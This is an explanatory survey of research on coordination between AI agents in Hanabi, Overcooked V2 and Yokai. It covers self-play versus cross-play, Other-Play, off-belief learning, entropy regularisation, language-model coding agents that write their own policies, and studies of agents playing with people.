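Suppose a player hints "red" whenever its partner's newest card is playable, and the partner has learned to respond by playing that card. If the player tries the red hint when the oldest card is playable instead, the partner still plays its newest card, the team loses a life, and the player learns not to use the hint that way. A code with red for the oldest card and yellow for the newest might work just as well, but the player can't discover this by changing one action. It would have to change both hints while its partner changed both responses.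 Using red for both cards would also make it a less reliable signal for the newest card, which a single trial would not reveal.

Bard and colleagues saw many agents get stuck. In 50 separate two-player runs of an actor-critic agent, in which one part of a network chooses actions and another estimates the final score, about a third of the agents stayed below 15 points and seemed to have stopped improving. (A babbling equilibrium, in which signals carry no information, is the extreme case.)

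Random experiments also make an agent's ordinary actions harder to interpret. Hu and Foerster (2019), in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calculate by how much. Suppose an agent with |U| possible actions picks one at random with probability ε and otherwise takes its preferred action. A teammate that sees action u should change the probability B(h) of each hidden situation h to

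P(h | u) ∝ [(1 − ε) · 1(u is the preferred action in h) + ε/|U|] · B(h),

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. The first term rules out situations in which the agent would have preferred another action. The second keeps them all possible, since the agent may have acted at random.

In two-player Hanabi, a player has up to 20 actions. Suppose a player gives the red hint exactly when its partner's newest card is playable, except that with probability ε it picks an action at random. If the card has a 10 per cent chance of being playable beforehand, a red hint raises that chance to 100 per cent when ε is 0, 95 per cent when ε is 0.1, and 70 per cent when ε is 0.5. The random actions that agents need to find a better code therefore make any code less useful.

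### The Bayesian Action Decoder: trying whole rules

Foerster, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this conflict by having agents experiment with whole rules instead of single actions. Each turn has four steps:

1. Both players calculate the same public belief, which gives the probability of each hidden card based only on what everyone knows, including hints, discards and earlier moves.
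2. From this belief, both players work out the same rule for the player whose turn it is. The rule gives an action for every hand that the partner might hold.
3. The active player looks at its partner's actual hand and takes the action that the rule gives.
4. Both players remove from the public belief all hands for which the rule gives a different action.

During training, the players choose rules partly at random, but they share the random numbers, so each knows which rule the other is following. In one game the rule might be "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, otherwise discard". In another it might use blue instead of red. The partner interprets the hint correctly in both games because it knows which rule is in use. The score then reflects how good the new rule is and isn't lowered by a partner that still follows the old one.

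A two-player game can begin with about 62 trillion combinations of hands, too many to track exactly. So the program keeps a separate probability for each card and estimates the fourth step from a sample of 3,000 hands in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

The best agent averaged 23.92 points under the rulebook's scoring, although it had trained under a more lenient rule that lets a team keep its points after losing its last life. Under one simple convention, the partner responded to a red or yellow hint by playing its newest card on its next turn more than 80 per cent of the time. Foerster and colleagues estimate that roughly 40 per cent of the players' information about their cards came from conventions, and the rest from card counting and the literal meaning of hints.

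However, a more conventional network scored within about a quarter of a point of this result without the public belief, after somewhat longer training. It received a summary of the hints but no explicit inferences from its partner's choices.

### The Simplified Action Decoder: showing the intended action

Hu and Foerster found a simpler way to keep actions informative. During training, each agent selects both the action it plays, which may be random, and the action it would have played without experimenting. Its teammates receive the second action as an extra input, so the terms with ε disappear from their calculation. After training, the agents stop experimenting and the two actions are always the same, so teammates no longer need the extra input.

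The first test was a small game in which two players each hold a card numbered 1 or 2. The first player chooses one of three actions, and the second sees that action before choosing its own. If both always choose the second action, they earn 8 points without communicating, whatever their cards. If the first player uses its action to reveal its card, they can earn 10 every time. Over 100 runs, a standard learner averaged about 9.5 points without the extra input and 9.97 with it.

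In two-player Hanabi, the extra input made little difference to the average score over 13 runs, which was 23.87 with it and 23.83 without it. The benefit was clearer with five players, who averaged 22.06 with it and 21.18 without it. The best two-player agent, which had also learned to predict hidden properties of the cards, averaged 24.08.

### SPARTA: searching during play

Lerer and colleagues improved the rule-based program SmartBot with a search method called SPARTA. All the players know the team's usual policy, which the researchers call the blueprint. A searching player chooses which deals to simulate by listing the hands it might hold and removing any for which the blueprint would have led its partner to act differently.

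When both players search, each also has to repeat the other's search. Facebook AI (2019) illustrates this with two players, Alice and Bob. After Alice moves, Bob works out what her search would have chosen for each hand he might hold. On her next turn, Alice has to repeat Bob's calculation, including for hands she can see he doesn't have, because Bob could not rule them out.

There can be nearly 10 million such hands, so the players agree on a limit. If more hands than that remain possible, a player follows the blueprint until later hints bring the number within the limit. With SmartBot as the blueprint, a game took about two hours on a single processor core when one player searched, and about 90 hours when both did.

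Lerer and colleagues prove that search cannot lower the expected score by more than

2TΔ|A| / √N,

where T is the maximum number of turns, Δ the range of possible scores, |A| the number of actions and N the number of simulated games per move. The guarantee is weak in practice. With 70 turns, a range of 25 points and 20 actions, it takes about 5 billion simulations per move to bring the limit down to one point. The measured scores are better evidence. Starting from the Simplified Action Decoder's 24.08, search by one player raised the average to 24.53, and search by both raised it to 24.61.

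| Method | Average, two players | Perfect games | Reported training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 20.64 | 2.5% | 100 million turns, about seven days on one graphics processor |
| Actor-critic | 22.73 | 15.1% | 20 billion turns, an estimated 100 years of processor time |
| Bayesian Action Decoder | 23.92 | 58.6% | 16.3 billion turns |
| Simplified Action Decoder | 24.08 | 56.1% | 72 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores and two graphics processors |
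| The same agent with SPARTA | 24.61 | 75.5% | No further training, but search during play |

*A Cooperative Benchmark*, a blog post announcing the software used in the Hanabi Challenge, estimates that 20 billion turns equal about 166 million hours of human play. The scores are also from the best agents the researchers found, not typical ones.

Facebook AI described its program as the first to exceed elite human players. Lerer and colleagues had no reliable statistics for the comparison, so they relied on the judgement of experienced players, who told them that top pairs aiming for a perfect score might reach 25 points in 60 to 70 per cent of games.

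### Self-play and cross-play scores

All these scores come from self-play. Let J(π¹, π²) be the average score when the first player follows policy π¹ and the second follows π². Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the aim of ordinary training as finding the pair of policies with the highest J(π¹, π²). If n separate runs each produce such a pair, we can also combine the first player from run i with the second player from run j. The two scores are then

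self-play = (1/n) Σ J(πᵢ¹, πᵢ²), summed over all runs i,

cross-play = 1/(n(n − 1)) Σ J(πᵢ¹, πⱼ²), summed over all i and j that differ.

In a table of scores for every pairing of runs, self-play is the average of the diagonal and cross-play is the average of the other entries. Two runs might learn opposite codes for the two-bit game, so that agent 1 sends the bit it sees in run 1 and the opposite bit in run 2.

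| | Agent 2 from run 1 | Agent 2 from run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 from run 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 from run 2 | 0 | 1 |

The self-play score is 1 and the cross-play score is 0. Training affects cross-play scores only by accident, because it never pairs agents from different runs.

Bard and colleagues compared how well their ten best actor-critic agents, from separate training runs, and their best Rainbow agent played Hanabi with copies of themselves and with one another. Each combination played 1,000 games. The agents scored 20 or more with copies of themselves but far less with one another, and some scored essentially zero with every other agent. Four-player teams that mixed two kinds of agent also did much worse than teams of copies.

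According to *A Cooperative Benchmark*, the mixed pairs of actor-critic agents averaged only 2 or 3 points, while a simple program that gives hints at random averages 5.1. The pairs' averages are low partly because a game scores zero when the players lose all their lives, so they may have played more cards correctly than their scores suggest. But they lost those lives by acting on hints they had misread, and would probably have done better to ignore each other's codes.

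Later agents had the same problem. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with the Simplified Action Decoder, using four network designs and three runs of each. The agents averaged 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

### How one convention leads to a lost game

Suppose that in one run, a blue hint comes to mean "play your leftmost card" and a red hint comes to mean "discard your leftmost card". In another run, the two colours have the opposite meanings. Both codes work equally well because the rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike. Suppose agent A from the first run then plays with agent B from the second.

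B's leftmost card is a green 1 that the team needs, and B has a blue card elsewhere in its hand. A hints blue to tell B to play the green 1, but B discards it. Later, B sees that A's leftmost card is useless and hints blue to tell A that it can discard the card, but A plays it and the team loses a life. Two more mistakes like this end the game with a score of zero.

Both agents followed their codes correctly. B's discard was a clue that something was wrong, but A had trained only with partners that shared its code, so it had no reason to learn what such a clue meant.

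Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways, so a code that gives each colour a different role has 119 other versions that work equally well. Two runs that each settled on a version at random would agree only once in 120 times. Real codes also differ in more than which colour has which role. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that used one colour to ask its partner to discard the first card, but the partner, which came from another run, took the hint as a request to play the second. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to show that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, and another that used them to show which card to play.

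Agents that draw strong conclusions from a partner's actions can be especially vulnerable. If a player rules out every hand that doesn't fit the policy it assumes its partner follows, an unfamiliar partner can lead it to rule out the hand it holds, or even every possible hand. When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with actor-critic agents, SmartBot always crashed because its partner made moves that its rules treated as impossible, and simple fixes only resulted in scores of zero.

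Copies of the same agent can also fail to coordinate. When two SmartBots searched without repeating each other's searches, Lerer and colleagues had to make each less certain of the other's policy to keep them from ruling out every possible hand. Even then, the average score fell from 22.99 to about 14 when the players departed from the blueprint policy for any expected gain. It rose as high as 24.18 when they departed only for larger gains, but it never beat the score when only one player searched.

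### What a high self-play score establishes

A high self-play score shows that a team has an effective shared code and that the training method can find one. This may be all a designer needs if every agent comes from the same source. Lerer and colleagues give as examples robots working together in a factory and self-driving cars from a single company.

We can learn very little from a self-play score about how well the agents would play with anyone else. Hu and colleagues also trained a version of the Simplified Action Decoder to predict whether each of its cards was playable, safe to discard or neither. This raised the self-play score only from 23.97 to 24.09, but it raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 17.65.

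A high score also doesn't show that agents can work out what an unfamiliar partner knows or intends. The Bayesian Action Decoder and SPARTA infer which hands would explain a partner's action. This resembles theory of mind, but it relies on knowing the partner's exact policy, which a player meeting a stranger doesn't have.

Agents trained separately can still be compatible. Bard and colleagues found that Rainbow agents from different runs learned nearly identical strategies, mostly using rank hints to show that the newest card was playable. They therefore included only one in their table, but two would probably have played well together. They suggest that the agents' very short memory limited the strategies they could learn. Rainbow had the lowest self-play score of the learning methods, so ranking methods by that score alone can favour those whose agents are harder to play with.

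Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, still described progress in Hanabi as mainly confined to self-play. Adding a cross-play test takes only a few more training runs. Hu and colleagues argue that agents which cannot cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to cooperate with people or with agents trained differently. A good cross-play score is less conclusive than a poor one, because agents trained by the same method may share habits that other partners lack.

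## How can agents coordinate with partners they have never met?

Agents from separate training runs tend to settle on different codes, even when all the codes work equally well. They could avoid this if training led them to policies that a stranger would also choose. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of finding training methods that do this. Designers are allowed to agree on a general method in advance but not on particular signals, and their agents meet for the first time in the test.

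### The lever game

Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without seeing the other's choice. The team scores 1 point if both choose the same one of the first nine levers, 0.9 if both choose the tenth, and nothing if their choices differ.

The tenth lever is the right choice because it is the only one a stranger can single out. Nothing distinguishes the other nine, so a player who wants one of them has to pick at random. Two players who do this match one time in nine and average 0.11 points, while two who choose the tenth lever always score 0.9.

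A player doesn't need to be sure that the stranger will reason this way. Suppose the stranger chooses the tenth lever with probability q and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Choosing the tenth lever then scores 0.9q on average, and choosing any other lever scores (1 − q)/9. The tenth lever is better whenever q is above 1/9.1, or about 11 per cent.

In self-play, by contrast, a pair that trains together can settle on the third lever, for example, and score 1 every time, so it has no reason to accept 0.9. It then fails with partners from other runs that settled on different levers.

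### Other-Play: training against relabelled partners

Hu and colleagues turned this reasoning into a training method called Other-Play. The designer first lists the task's symmetries, the ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In the lever game, any rearrangement of the nine equal levers is a symmetry. If Φ is the set of symmetries, the two training objectives are

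self-play: maximise J(π¹, π²),

Other-Play: maximise the average of J(π¹, φ(π²)) over all φ in Φ,

where φ(π²) is the partner's policy after relabelling. The policy "always choose the third lever" scores 1 in self-play. Under Other-Play it scores only 1/9, because the relabelling is equally likely to send the partner to any of the nine levers. The tenth lever keeps its place, so choosing it scores 0.9 under both objectives.

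The average score across equivalent versions of a policy is a good guide to how well agents that have never met will do together, because separate training runs are equally likely to find each version. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better by using another method.

This argument assumes that the agents share no labels. In the two-bit game, swapping 0 and 1 in the messages is a symmetry, so even a perfect code scores ½ under Other-Play, the same as silence. Two people would probably send the bit they saw, because they already share the names "0" and "1".

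In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable, so they can be relabelled in 120 ways without changing the game. During training, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other. It relabels cards, stacks and hints together, so a hint keeps its literal meaning. But a code such as "blue means play your newest card" stops working, because the partner may see the hint as any colour.

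When Hu and colleagues added Other-Play to the Simplified Action Decoder, its agents' average cross-play score rose from 2.52 to 15.32 points, with almost no loss in self-play. For the version that also predicted whether cards were playable, the cross-play average rose from 17.65 to 22.07.

Other-Play can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One agent used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling the colours doesn't change that rule. The simplest networks coordinated almost perfectly with one another, but more complex ones developed different strategies of this kind. The designer must also know the task's symmetries, which may be hard to find in tasks less orderly than a card game.

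### Off-belief learning: limiting what actions imply

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, avoid the need for a list of symmetries by controlling what agents infer from one another's actions. During training, an agent interprets all past actions as if a fixed reference policy, π₀, had chosen them. It expects everyone to follow the new policy, π₁, from then on. After a history h, the value of action a is

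Q(a | h) = Σ P(s | h, π₀) · V(s, a, π₁),

summed over the situations s that the agent might be in. The first factor is the probability of the situation if everyone has followed π₀ so far. The second is the expected score from taking action a there and following π₁ afterwards.

π₀ is usually a player that acts at random. Such a player has no reason for choosing a red hint, so its partner learns only which cards are red. The agent therefore relies only on grounded information, but it can still plan to give useful hints because it expects its partner to act sensibly on them.

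Hu and colleagues demonstrate this with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game and earn 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess and earn half a point.

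Pairs trained together in self-play use the light. Some runs learn that "on" means cat and others that it means dog, so pairs from different runs score 10 or −10 and average about 0. In off-belief learning, Bob assumes Alice set the light at random, so he learns nothing from it. A guess would then be worth 0 on average, so he takes the half point. Alice can foresee this, so signalling is worth only 0.5 to her. Ending the game is worth 1 and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5, so she removes the barrier.

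Separate runs should arrive at the same policy because π₀ fixes in advance how agents interpret every past action. An agent can then work out what to do on the last turn, then on the turn before it, and so on. When two actions are equally good, it chooses them equally often, so separate runs don't break ties differently.

The first policy can then serve as π₀ for a second round of training. A level 2 agent interprets past actions as if a level 1 agent had taken them. For example, it assumes that a partner who passes up an apparently good move probably knows a reason to avoid it. Level 3 builds on level 2 in the same way, so conventions return gradually and in the same order in every run.

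In two-player Hanabi, level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play and 20.85 in cross-play without knowing any conventions. Bouzy's program that acted only on fully identified cards averaged just 11.1. The level 1 scores show that this program's weakness came mostly from playing badly rather than from reading hints literally. Level 4 agents averaged 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play, while Other-Play agents with the same kind of network scored 24.14 and 21.77.

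The method needs a simulator that can replay imagined situations, and it assumes that players take turns. For a game with simultaneous moves, the designer must order the choices and hide the first choice from the second player. In the lever game, this leads to the wrong answer. The second player assumes that the first chose at random from all ten levers, so each ordinary lever seems worth 0.1 and the tenth only 0.09. The second player therefore picks an ordinary lever, the first player expects this and does the same, and they match one time in nine.

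In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) train a series of agents, each of which learns to play well with the one a level below, starting from a random player. This method requires neither a list of symmetries nor imagined replays. In the animal game, a level 1 agent ends the game for 1 point because it expects its partner to guess at random. When Cui and colleagues trained the levels one after another, each agent adapted too closely to a fixed partner and picked up arbitrary signals. They got better results by training all levels at once, along with a final agent that learned to play with the whole series.

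### Strong entropy regularisation: keeping choices open

Ordinary training can also produce compatible agents if it discourages them from committing to one option too early. Many learning methods keep agents experimenting by adding a small reward equal to α times the entropy of their choices, where α is a coefficient. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and is calculated as −Σ p(a) log p(a), summed over the available actions. It is zero when the agent always takes the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely.

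Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, prove that every Dec-POMDP has a threshold for α above which training always leads to the same joint policy, regardless of the starting point. This policy treats symmetric options alike. In their simplest example, two players each choose A, B or C at the same time.

| | Partner chooses A | Partner chooses B | Partner chooses C |
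|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Choose B | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Choose C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair of agents trained by self-play learns to choose A together or B together, which earns 2 points. If one chooses A and the other B, they lose 2 points. If half the training runs learn A and half learn B, agents from different runs therefore average 0 when paired at random, and they would do better to choose C, which earns 1 point. A large enough entropy reward, which favors random choices, keeps both players choosing A and B equally often during training. The gains and losses from matching and mismatching then cancel out, so choosing A or B earns a point only when the partner chooses C. That averages less than 1 point, so both players come to prefer C. After training, the researchers make each agent always take its most probable action, which removes the leftover randomness.

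Forkel and colleagues trained agents to play Hanabi with independent PPO, a standard learning algorithm. In two-player games, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the average cross-play score from 15.45 to 24.45, and a slightly different network reached 24.46. The previous record was 24.30. With four players, the same increase in α raised the average from 0.31 to 24.10.

| Training method, two-player Hanabi | Self-play | Cross-play |
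|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| The same with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| The same with Other-Play and card prediction | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |
| Independent PPO, α = 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| Independent PPO, α = 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 |

The theorem doesn't fully explain these results. It applies to exact, infinitely small training steps and to policies with a separate setting for every possible history, but real training takes noisy steps and uses a neural network. An earlier version of the paper extended the theorem to noisy steps, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that part of the proof and withdrew it.

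A symmetric policy may also be a poor one. Forkel and colleagues changed the animal game so that removing the barrier carried a penalty of 8 points. The best policy for strangers is still to remove it, which earns 2 points in total, while ending the game earns 1. But if Bob always guesses and is right with probability q, removing the barrier earns an average of 10(2q − 1) − 8 points, which is more than 1 only if q is above 95 per cent. A strong entropy reward makes Bob guess too randomly to be right that often, so Alice learns to end the game. When the penalty was 3 points, Bob only had to be right more than 70 per cent of the time, and the method found the best policy.

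This method also fails in the lever game. Above the threshold, both players choose nearly at random, so they come to prefer the ordinary levers, worth about 0.1 each, to the tenth, worth about 0.09. Other-Play succeeds there because it evaluates a lever by what happens when both players commit to it, rather than by how well it does against a partner that chooses at random.

### Two harder tests: Overcooked V2 and Yokai

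Researchers have turned to other games because cross-play scores in Hanabi are so close to the maximum. In Yokai, players rearrange face-down cards to group them by colour. Each player looks at cards privately and can inform the partner by moving cards or leaving hints. When Forkel and colleagues raised α far enough to close the gap between self-play and cross-play in Yokai, the agents could no longer play effectively.

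Overcooked V2 is the version of the cooking game Overcooked that hides information from players. The recipe changes at random, and a correct dish earns 20 points while a wrong one loses 20. Its six standard layouts test three ways of finding out what to cook:

- In the demonstration layouts, a player who knows the recipe can show it by putting the right ingredients in a shared pot.
- In the grounded layouts, a player can press a button that reveals the recipe for 5 points.
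- In the test-time layouts, players have only signals without a fixed meaning, so they have to agree on a code during the game by seeing which dishes succeed.

Agents trained by self-play averaged 145 points with their own partners in the simpler test-time layout, but −81 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score only to −3.

### Coding agents that write their own policies

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose language models to write policies as computer programs, rather than developing the new training algorithms that researchers had expected further progress to need. Each model could edit files and run code in its usual coding software, such as Codex or Claude Code. It received the rules of the game but no strategies, internet access or simulator source code.

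Chirra and colleagues gave a model up to two hours to write a program, run it with a copy of itself and revise it. They told the model that the program would have to work with programs from other, independent runs, and warned it against private conventions. The model could not test this compatibility directly, because it received scores only from self-play. The researchers repeated the process six times per model, with a fresh start and a differently worded prompt each time. They then had the finished programs play with one another, without further help from the language models.

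| Overcooked V2 layout | Other-Play | Best earlier method | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration, simple | 47 | 112 | 191 | 196 |
| Demonstration, wide | 62 | 62 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −9 | 83 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −3 | 7 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

(The figures are average cross-play scores.)

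The test-time results are the most striking because a fixed strategy can't reliably solve those layouts with an unfamiliar partner. The programs signalled a code through their behaviour, checked whether the partner followed it, and switched codes if the partner didn't.

In Yokai with nine cards and perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 in cross-play, against 4.8 for Other-Play. Ordinary training reached 7.5 in self-play but only 1.6 in cross-play, so the programs nearly matched its self-play score while remaining compatible with one another. When players could forget cards, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 6.5 and Other-Play scored 0.0. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, though over only 25 games.

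Programs written by different models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Weaker models did much worse. In the first version of Yokai, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 4.7, which was no better than Other-Play. In Hanabi, without agreed conventions, even the strongest models' programs averaged about 19.5 points in cross-play, well below the best trained agents.

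A more capable model doesn't automatically write a more compatible program. Chirra and colleagues also asked models only to maximise their self-play score in Overcooked V2. The stronger models scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, because they were better at finding specialised codes. Telling a model that it would meet strangers was therefore an important part of the method. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote alternative partners to test its program against.

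### Why did earlier language models fail?

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) had reached a much more negative conclusion with older models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models either chose each move themselves or wrote a program in a single attempt, and they often failed even in very small games. When choosing moves themselves, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of nine games.

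In the animal game, mixed pairs of models scored well below the 5 points they could have guaranteed by removing the barrier. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that it had no inherent reason to prefer either meaning of the light, but used "on" to mean cat. GPT-5.2 called "on" for dog the natural convention, guessed dog and lost 10 points.

When Hayler and colleagues told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it removed the barrier only about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent. It switched the light on regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal meant nothing, even though two copies of a model might be expected to find the same convention natural. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, had chosen the safe policy more reliably than several larger ones, but they too became less cautious when told that their partner was a copy.

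Hayler and colleagues gave every agent a short text of general principles about coordination. With it, the models consistently removed the barrier. The rules of zero-shot coordination allow the text because it doesn't mention any particular game.

The two studies differ in their models, games and procedures, so the newer one doesn't simply overturn the older. To separate the effects of these differences, Chirra and colleagues asked newer models to write a program in one attempt, as in the earlier study. GPT-6 Astra still beat the strongest trained agents in nine of ten settings, which suggests that the model itself made a difference. Revision also helped. In nine-card Yokai with perfect memory, GPT-6 Astra's cross-play average was 5.7 after one attempt and 7.3 after revision.

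Results for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that how a model is used also matters. Programs it wrote beat every earlier method in Overcooked V2, but Hayler and colleagues found that when it chose moves directly in the animal game, it removed the barrier far less often than GPT-5.2. A model that can write a robust strategy may still risk an arbitrary signal when it has to choose a single move.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

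Chirra and colleagues tested four of the models for prior knowledge of Overcooked V2 by asking them to name its six layouts, draw each one and describe how to coordinate in it. GPT-6 Astra could not name any layout and scored zero for its descriptions of coordination strategies, although its programs had beaten every earlier method. Both Claude models named all six layouts, but none of the four models drew any layout exactly.

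These answers make it unlikely that GPT-6 Astra recalled a solution, but it may still have benefited from material that it can't reproduce on request. Chirra and colleagues also designed two new layouts, which the models can't have seen. In cross-play, GPT-6 Astra averaged 66 points on one and 77 on the other, while agents trained with independent PPO averaged 31 and 36. The new layouts kept the familiar rules and ingredients, so they test for memorised layouts better than for general knowledge of the game.

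General knowledge may even be part of why the programs are compatible. Models that have learned from much the same text may choose the same obvious roles or signals, as two people would in the two-bit game. That helps them coordinate with each other, but it may not help with partners that lack the same background.

### Is cross-play between training runs a fair test?

Most of the scores above come from pairing agents from separate runs of one program, each with a different random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Two companies using the same method would each write their own program, however, and small technical differences might make their agents incompatible.

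Wolski and colleagues tested this with Other-Play in Yokai. They made 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type, learning rate schedule and starting weights, and trained eight agents with each. They discarded 11 implementations whose agents scored below 5 in self-play. Among the remaining 11, agents from the same implementation averaged 4.89 together and agents from different implementations averaged 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error.

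This supports the usual test, but only for one game, one learning algorithm and one coordination method. The same researchers made all 22 versions, so the versions probably differed less than programs by independent teams would. A small difference also does not mean that agents coordinate well, since GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 7.3 in a version of the same game.

Other results show that details of training can matter a lot. Changing α alone raised the score of Forkel and colleagues' agents from 15.45 points to 24.45. In the off-belief learning study, Other-Play agents usually asked a partner to play a card by naming its rank. They averaged 22.81 points with a partner that did the same, but 4.05 with one that had earned extra rewards for colour hints early in training. Level 4 agents from off-belief learning depended less on the partner's habits, scoring 14.46 with the first partner and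 21.78 with the second.

### What if the agents disagree about the task?

The tests so far also assume that the task is common knowledge, meaning all agents know exactly what it is, know that the others know, and so on. In the lever game, both players know that the tenth lever pays 0.9. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination* that this is rarely true outside games. For example, rescue robots from different manufacturers may have different sensors and perceive the same disaster site differently.

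Their version of the lever game has three levers with random payoffs that average 5 points. Each player sees its own inaccurate estimate of every payoff, and the team loses 2 points if the players choose different levers. Suppose the first two levers each pay 7. One player sees 7.2 and 6.9, and the other sees 6.8 and 7.3. If each chooses the lever that looks best, the team loses 2 points, although agreeing on either lever would have earned it 7.

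Anwar and colleagues show that when agents have different descriptions of a task, designers can still treat the problem as an ordinary Dec-POMDP. The true task becomes part of the hidden state of the world, and each agent's description of it becomes part of that agent's private observations. Existing methods such as Other-Play can then deal with disagreement about the task. The agents no longer need to know the exact task, but they must still share a general idea of which tasks are likely and how inaccurate each agent's description tends to be.

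Agents trained this way coordinated better than self-play agents. But when only one agent had accurate information, the pair did only as well as two poorly informed agents. Anwar and colleagues then varied the accuracy of the descriptions during training and let the agents play 16 rounds, with each seeing the other's previous choice. The better-informed agent could now guide the other, and the pair did about as well as if both had known the true payoffs. Training only one of the two agents like this helped little, so designers still have to agree on the method.

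Language models can also disagree because of how a task is worded. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with "red light" and "blue light", GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B ended the game more often. German instructions made Qwen3-14B end the game more often still. The payoffs were the same in every version. Changes of wording had less effect on Chirra and colleagues' coding agents, whose programs still worked together even though each run had its own version of the instructions.

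## Can agents trained on these tasks cooperate with people?

Agents that coordinate well with one another may still coordinate badly with people. When Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play, they also had people play Hanabi with two trained agents. The one trained by ordinary self-play averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in random seed, but 9.15 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people, several points below its usual cross-play score.

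People are unusual partners because they bring conventions learned from other people. They also adapt during a session, get tired and form opinions of their partners, and they can stop playing. Bard and colleagues noticed that people playing Hanabi online often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach.

### The H-Group conventions

Many experienced players follow the conventions of the H-Group, an online community that began in February 2016. According to the group's *About* page, members wrote the conventions down as the list grew. Newcomers start with *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour. The group's *learning path* sets out the other conventions in levels, and newer players say before a game which level they want to play.

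Suppose Bob holds five cards, with the newest on the left, and neither he nor Alice has received any hints. The red stack has reached 2. Alice tells Bob that his second and fourth cards are red. The rules give him only their colour, but the basic conventions in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* let him work out more:

1. The oldest card without a hint is the "chop", the one its owner will normally discard next. Bob's chop is his fifth card, and Alice's hint did not include it.
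2. Each hint is mainly about one card, its "focus". This is the chop if the hint includes it, and otherwise the leftmost card that had no earlier hint. Here it is the second card.
3. A hint can ask a player to keep a card only if that card is on the chop. Alice must therefore want Bob to play his second card, which should be the red 3.
4. Players avoid pointing out cards that the team will never need, so the fourth card should be the red 4 or 5.

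If Alice had pointed to the second and fifth cards instead, the fifth would have been the focus. Bob would then have to consider whether she wanted him to play it or keep it. If one red 4 were already in the discard pile, for example, the fifth card could be either the red 3 or the last red 4.

Other players would read the same hint differently. In *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, a forum thread by Eton2343, dmpr0 and Jellby, one player explains that people on the website Board Game Arena don't treat the chop as the focus of a colour hint. So one of them might play the second card. Board Game Arena's *Tips hanabi* recommends discussing conventions before a game, because a team that mixes them is "doomed to fail".

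### Equal scores, different opinions

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) compared an Other-Play agent with SmartBot, the rule-based program that uses human-style conventions. Twenty-nine adults each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. They rated their partner after each game and compared the two at the end.

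The researchers expected the Other-Play agent to score higher than SmartBot and be more popular. They found no significant difference in score (p = 0.71), although with so few participants they could have missed a moderate one. Participants clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every measure, including trust and teamwork. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reports that people found the learned agent "unpredictable, unreliable, and untrustworthy" and felt negatively about it even when the team scored well.

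Most of the dislike for the Other-Play agent came from experienced players. The 19 most experienced participants rated it worse than the other ten did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Experienced players may have had firmer expectations about what a hint should mean, which SmartBot met more often.

Scores rose from the first set of games to the second, and Siu and colleagues think this was because the participants adapted to their partners. An average over a few games may therefore understate how well a person and an agent could eventually play together.

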